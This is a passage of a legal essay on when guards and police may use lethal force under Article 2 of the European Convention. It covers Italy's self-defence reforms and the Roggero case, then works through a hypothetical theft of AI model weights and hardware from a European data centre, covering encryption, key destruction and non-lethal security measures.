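Roggero surrendered at Bollate prison, near Milan, in July and asked for a pardon. The governing parties competed to support him, and President Sergio Mattarella's office replied that under the constitution only the president can grant pardons (Briotti, 2026, *La corsa del centrodestra per la grazia al gioielliere Mario Roggero*). In September judges in Milan refused to postpone the sentence. In October another jeweller, from Catania, received a pardon after serving part of his sentence, but La Repubblica's *Grazia al gioielliere* reported no sign of one for Roggero.

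His lawyers have considered a complaint to Strasbourg, according to Targatocn's *Condanna Roggero, i legali guardano al ricorso alla Corte Europa* (2026). Article 2 would hardly help him, because it protects the men he shot. He might try Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it, and argue that the word "always" misled him. That argument looks weak, because the first paragraph of article 52 has always required a present danger, and the Court of Cassation had confirmed a year before the shooting that the reform did not change this.

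### The case for the reforms and the case against

Supporters of the 2006 law thought the proportionality requirement left people without an adequate defence against violent attackers. By 2019, Difonte explains, people dissatisfied with that law objected less to verdicts than to the fact that defenders still faced a criminal investigation and trial. The 2019 law was meant to give defenders as much immunity as possible, including from civil claims. A shopkeeper facing a robber has seconds to decide and may be too frightened to judge the danger well, while the police may be too far away to help.

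The point about trials is serious, because a prosecution can ruin someone who is eventually acquitted. But however the law defines self-defence, somebody still has to investigate whether the intruder was violent and whether the danger was over.

Critics reply that the reforms addressed a problem that barely existed. Rossi examined 94 Court of Cassation rulings from 2000 to 2020 on self-defence in homes and workplaces. The court accepted the defence in nine, sent 20 back to lower courts and rejected it in nearly all the others. Only 27 cases began with a theft or robbery, 12 of them at business premises. In 21 of the 27, the intruder fled on noticing that someone was there. When the court rejected the defence, it was usually because there had been no present danger or no need for force, and neither reform changed those requirements. Rossi concludes that the 2006 law did not change the outcome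 of any case she studied.

Rossi also fears that the slogan "defence is always legitimate" may encourage people to arm themselves and shoot. Home and workplace cases rose from 2.9% of the court's self-defence rulings before the 2006 law to 4.7% afterwards. This is weak evidence for her concern, because the earlier figure rests on six cases and, as she notes, convicted people may have become more willing to appeal. Her study also leaves out cases that prosecutors dropped and acquittals that nobody appealed, so the reforms may have had more effect in the lower courts than she could detect.

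While parliament was still debating the 2019 reform, Gatta (2018) called it hasty in *Sulla legittima difesa "domiciliare"*. He discussed the case of Birolo, whom the Court of Cassation had just cleared because he had made an excusable mistake about the danger. The existing law could therefore protect someone who misjudged an intruder. A supporter of the reform could answer that Birolo still had to go through the courts to be cleared.

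The dispute has resumed since Roggero's conviction. In July 2026 the League, a right-wing party in the governing coalition, introduced a bill in the Senate to add a paragraph to article 52. According to Sky TG24's *Legittima difesa, scontro su proposta Lega* (2026), the bill would exempt from punishment "any reaction" immediately after an armed attack in a person's own home or business, even if the reaction was disproportionate, the danger had ended or the reaction was not truly defensive. The bill's sponsor, Claudio Borghi, said that Roggero would be free the day after it passed, because Italian law applies the abolition of an offence retroactively. Forza Italia, another party in the coalition, opposed the bill.

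The bill would do little for a data-centre guard facing unarmed thieves, and because it refers to a person's "own" business, it may not cover employees. But it could protect a shopkeeper who shot a robber in the back after an armed raid. It would remove the requirement of a present danger, which the Court of Cassation has used to keep article 52 compatible with Article 2. Italy would then struggle to show that its criminal law still deterred people from killing robbers who had given up.

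## A theft of AI weights and hardware, worked through

German law conflicts most with Article 2 when thieves take something valuable without threatening anyone, and thieves who broke into a data centre would probably try to do that. Criminals already steal AI hardware on a large scale in the United States, and at least one big theft of computer chips has occurred in Europe. There seems to be no public record of anyone carrying a leading model's weights out of a building, so that part of the example is hypothetical.

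### What thieves could carry

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters the model has and how precisely the company stores each one. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Either file fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so thieves might prefer to pull out the drives that already hold the weights.

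A company can make the same file much slower to steal over a network by limiting the outgoing connection. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to send. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, proposes a physical limit of this kind around the systems that hold the weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Better protection against hackers may therefore make drives more attractive to thieves, including the drives that a company sends out by road.

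*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights. Most involve hacking or insiders, but seven involve unauthorised physical access, and one of those is an armed break-in. RAND's example is a Chicago data centre where attackers incapacitated the guard and took servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. The report also describes five levels of security. At the second, a company guards its data centres and keeps its encryption keys in a dedicated system. At the third, it keeps the buildings guarded or locked at all times and regularly sweeps them for intruders and unauthorised devices.

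Newer work sets stricter requirements for the building and the chips. The draft standard would require a small chamber with two sets of doors at every entrance and would have people work in pairs near the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' security to withstand physical attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running models, with one-way data links. Companies could build these facilities now with proven technology, but the limits on software, connections and access make them unsuitable for most commercial work.

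In the clearest recent European theft, criminals stole more than €15 million of computer chips from a lorry in the Netherlands in the summer of 2026, according to Transport Online's *Grootste ladingroof ooit uit vrachtwagen in Nederland* (2026). Sources quoted in the article called it the largest theft ever from a lorry in the country. The chips had come from the United States through Schiphol airport, and may not have been AI chips. In an older case, thieves in Iceland took about 600 cryptocurrency-mining computers from data centres. CoinGeek reported that eleven people had been arrested but the machines had not been found.

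The American figures are larger. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reported an expert's estimate that over $100 million in components had been stolen since June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of cargo thefts of all kinds fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, while the average haul rose from around $200,000 to nearly $275,000, which suggests thieves are choosing their loads more carefully.

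Many of these thefts would give a guard no reason to use force. In *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware*, Bild (2026) described a lorry that collected six pallets in Oakland, California, and never arrived in Texas. It carried the logo of the haulage company that the staff were expecting.

### Unarmed intruders at the racks

Suppose three people use a copied pass to enter a commercial data centre in Europe at three in the morning, while a fourth waits outside in a van. Two load servers onto a trolley, and the third pulls drives out of a storage rack. They might meet a police officer answering the alarm, a guard posted there by the government, or a guard who works for the company. In this example each has a pistol, although a company guard in Britain would not normally carry one.

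Under *Nachova*, the police officer may not shoot, because the intruders have not attacked anyone and the officer suspects them only of theft. The government's guard is also a state agent, so the same rule applies, and after *Nika* the importance of the building makes no difference. Even if a national court acquitted the shooter, the state could still be found to have violated Article 2.

For the company guard, the answer depends on the country. In England, a jury would almost certainly find the shot disproportionate. In Italy, the special presumption for business premises applies only if people are in danger. In Germany, a court might acquit a guard who had escalated through the required stages. But dismantling servers, or waiting 17 minutes for a file to copy, usually takes long enough for the police to arrive, and in that case the guard must leave the matter to them.

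If the thieves copy the weights onto a drive of their own, they may not have stolen any property in the legal sense. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, meaning to return it, had not stolen the confidential information in it. The guard could still detain the thieves for other offences, such as unauthorised access to a computer, but would find it harder to argue that the force was protecting property. German law lets people defend a broader range of interests, which could well include a company's secrets.

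### An intruder attacks a guard

One of the intruders now swings a crowbar at a guard's head. All three defenders may shoot if they honestly believe that nothing less would save a life. The police officer and the government's guard can rely on the defence purpose, as the officer did in *Chebab*. The company guard can rely on the ordinary law of self-defence, which protects people in every country discussed here. A colleague who sees the attack may shoot on the same terms.

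The attack justifies force only against the attacker. If another thief walks off with the drive during the fight, none of the three may treat that thief as dangerous too. Similarly, the gendarme in *Toubache* could not treat the passengers like the driver. The justification ends when the attack ends. The pensioner in Sittensen and the jeweller Mario Roggero both fired at robbers who were leaving, and both were convicted.

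A guard's own pistol can make a scuffle more dangerous, because an intruder might grab it. The guard may then honestly believe that only a shot will save them in what would otherwise have been an ordinary scuffle. That belief may be a good defence for the guard, but the danger is also a reason for the site's operator to consider whether guards who patrol the server hall should carry guns at all.

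### The van

The driver pulls away with the servers and the drive on board. Under *Toubache*, the police officer and the government's guard may not fire at a departing van that endangers nobody, even if they aim at the tyres.

A company guard who killed the driver might still have a defence in Germany, because the thieves had not yet got the goods safely away. But an acquittal would expose Germany to a serious complaint in Strasbourg. The guard would have little chance of a defence in England, or in Italy after following the van onto the public road.

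If the driver instead aims the van at someone, the result is closer to *Ghaoui*. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* describes thieves doing something similar on the road, ramming escort cars from behind and using a police technique that makes a car spin. Any of the three defenders may fire to save a person in the path of such a vehicle, or inside a car it is ramming, if they honestly think a shot is the only way to do so.

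Shooting the driver of a van to protect someone in its path will often not be absolutely necessary. A bullet does not stop a moving van, which may still hit that person after the driver is dead. If the person can step aside, a police officer or state guard would struggle to show that shooting met this test.

### Armed thieves with a violent record

The hardest version of the break-in is one in which the thieves are dangerous. Suppose the police recognise two of the four from a robbery in which they shot a guard, and one of them has a pistol in his belt. The ban in *Nachova* then no longer applies, but a police officer or state guard may still fire only if it is absolutely necessary.

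Shooting the man may well be necessary if he draws the pistol, or runs with it in his hand towards people he might shoot. It is much harder to justify if he leaves the pistol in his belt and climbs a fence into an empty industrial estate. As *Guerdner* shows, a violent record cannot replace evidence of danger at the time. But it does affect what a guard may honestly believe, because a guard who knows that a man has shot someone before will reasonably see a sudden movement of his hand as more threatening.

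These facts help the company guard most in Italy, where armed intruders will usually create the danger to people that the presumption requires. The guard must still prove that the danger was present and that force was needed. In England and Germany, the pistol helps to show that an attack was about to happen, but a thief who has thrown it away and is running off empty-handed is no longer attacking anyone.

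### Stopping thieves without lethal force

Guards can take most useful measures without putting anyone's life at risk. The double-door chamber in the draft standard can hold an intruder between two locked doors until the police come. In most of Europe, company guards may also detain an intruder this way, but they must hand the person over promptly. The doors need an emergency release because people trapped inside during a fire could die.

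Some data centres have systems that put out fires by flooding a room with gas. Carbon dioxide can kill at the concentration needed to do this, so a guard who released it to stop thieves would be using potentially lethal force.

Guards can keep the van inside by raising the bollards when the alarm sounds. But raising one just in front of a van at full speed could kill the driver, and a court would have to ask whether that was justified, just as if the guard had fired. Spikes that deflate the tyres slowly are safer, but somebody has to lay them before the van arrives, and the soldiers in *Kelly* had no time to do that.

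Guards may also physically restrain a thief. The main danger is keeping the person face down for too long, which led to the breach in *S.T. v. the Czech Republic*. Guards should turn a handcuffed person onto their side or sit them up as soon as they can, and someone should monitor the person's breathing.

If the thieves get away, guards can note the number plate and leave the pursuit to the police. According to Bild, investigators of the Oakland theft traced the lorry through several long stops in California and then lost it. A tracker hidden among the servers might have led them further, though thieves can find trackers or block their signals. Hardware is still worth recovering late, but by then the thieves may have copied any weights, and the best argument for shooting is based on this difference.

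### The argument from the danger of a stolen model

Under this argument, the drive counts as a weapon because a stolen model might help somebody kill many people. Once the thieves have copied it, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. RAND counted one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The police in *Nachova* could have looked for the fugitives again the next day, but here the gate may be the last place where anyone can prevent the harm. A government could add that the Court accepted even deliberate killing to avert mass deaths in *McCann*, and cite the remark in *Guerdner* about irreversible consequences.

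The premise about danger is plausible. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Someone who had stolen the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

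This evidence helps the government less than it may seem to. It mainly concerns hacking, which can kill people if it shuts down a hospital or a power grid but usually does not. People can also get models with dangerous skills without stealing them. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test even after Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed cyberattack material from its training. Moonshot has since published the model's weights. A government would have to show what the stolen model added to the danger that already existed.

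No court has decided whether the defence purpose covers force against someone stealing a dangerous model. The Court would probably hold that it does not, at least when the thief is only driving away.

#### Unlawful violence and later choices

The first difficulty is the wording of Article 2, which allows force in defence of people "from unlawful violence". A thief carrying a drive is not committing violence. In *McCann*, the soldiers believed that the bombers were ready to detonate a bomb themselves at the press of a button. The stolen drive would lead to deaths only if the thieves delivered it, the buyer could decrypt and run the model, somebody chose to use it in a deadly attack, the model made a real difference, and the attack succeeded.

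If each of these five steps had a 60% chance, all five would happen only about 8% of the time. Someone who simply counted expected deaths might still want to shoot, because an 8% chance of a thousand deaths is 80 deaths on average, and there are only a few people in the van. Calling the risk speculative does not fully answer this argument.

A better answer is that nobody at the gate could know these numbers, and the same calculation would justify far too much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how behind AI progress exists partly in people's heads, and that some of it might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. If remote danger were enough, the police could shoot an engineer leaving the country with that knowledge. Very few people would accept that, and a strict reading of "unlawful violence" rules out both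 shots.

#### How close the danger must be

In a case about climate change, the European Court of Human Rights explained how close a risk to life must be for Article 2 to apply. An association of older women and four of its members had complained in *Case of Verein Klimaseniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Grand Chamber said that Article 2 would apply only if there was a "real and imminent" risk to life, meaning a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" that is close enough to the harm, both materially and in time. It found a breach of Article 8, on private and family life, but none of Article 2.

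The judgment is useful here only as an analogy, because its test is for when people can complain that a state has failed to protect them, not for when a state may kill. Still, a danger too remote to give the state even an ordinary duty to act could hardly justify a fatal shot. The European Court of Human Rights' guide gives *Brincat v Malta* (2014) as an example, in which former ship-repair workers had been exposed to asbestos, which can cause a rare cancer. Article 2 did not apply to some of them because their present illnesses were neither life-threatening nor bound to lead to that cancer.

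The Grand Chamber's climate ruling does not establish that an irreversible danger may be treated as imminent when the response is lethal force. A government's lawyer would point out that the Grand Chamber also told courts to read the test in the light of the "irreversibility" of climate change, and that a leak of weights is irreversible too. But the Court was deciding how early a state must start to regulate emissions, which a state can do without killing anyone.

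The argument would be much stronger if violence were already under way. Suppose an intruder at a terminal is using the model to cut the power to a hospital, and the guard can stop the attack in time only by shooting. The guard would then be shooting to defend patients from an attack in progress, not to protect the value or secrecy of the weights, which would make the case much more like *McCann*.

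#### Doubt about what the drive holds

A guard cannot tell by looking at a drive whether it holds the whole model, part of it, payroll records or nothing. The thieves may not know either. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a theft in which the criminals had evidently expected more valuable cargo.

The guard's belief about the drive would come almost entirely from what other people had said about the model. If managers had told the guards as fact that any stolen drive could be used to kill thousands, when the managers knew only that this might be true, they would have repeated the briefing error in *McCann*.

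#### Encryption and destroying keys

The company often has another way to stop thieves from using a stolen drive. If it has encrypted the weights, the file is useless without a key, which the company can keep in a separate device. When the alarm sounds, someone in the control room can destroy the key for the stolen drive, which also makes any copies of the encrypted file useless. The company needs a backup of the weights under a different key, or it will lose the model too.

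The method fails if an insider has already given the thieves the key, or if they copied the weights after the system had decrypted them. The weights are most exposed while the model is running, because the chips need them in readable form. Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but RAND notes that attackers can freeze the memory to slow this loss and then recover data such as keys. The draft standard would require tamper-resistant chips, but Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop.

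Destroying keys will not work against every thief, but it works best against the one in this example, who has pulled a drive from a rack and is leaving with it in a van. If the control room can make the drive useless in a few seconds, nobody can sensibly claim that shooting the driver is absolutely necessary to prevent misuse of the model.

### What the state must plan

A state that posts armed guards at a data centre has months to prepare, so it would have little excuse for breaching the planning duty in *McCann*.

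Planning should start with securing the equipment, before anyone writes orders on firearms. If the government thinks the weights are dangerous enough to need armed guards, it should provide them only if the company encrypts the weights, stores the keys separately and installs physical barriers. It would be hard to argue to the Court that a killing was necessary if the company had left the weights unencrypted. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, could help officials find gaps in security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft covers threats to buildings used for training and running models and makes basic recommendations.

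The orders should then allow guards to fire only to protect people. They should expressly forbid them to fire because someone has crossed a line, picked up a drive or started a van. The Albanian guards' plan in *Nika* lacked any such limit.

Where guards stand matters almost as much. The government should keep them out of the path of vehicles, behind barriers they can close remotely. It should also give them radios, protective equipment and weapons less deadly than guns. It should rehearse its response to the break-in with the local police, find out how long the police take to arrive at night, and decide who is in charge if police, state guards and company staff are all on site.

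The guards also need accurate information during a break-in, including any doubts about it. The control room should tell them as soon as it has destroyed the keys, because a guard who knows that the drive in the van is now useless has one less reason to use a gun.
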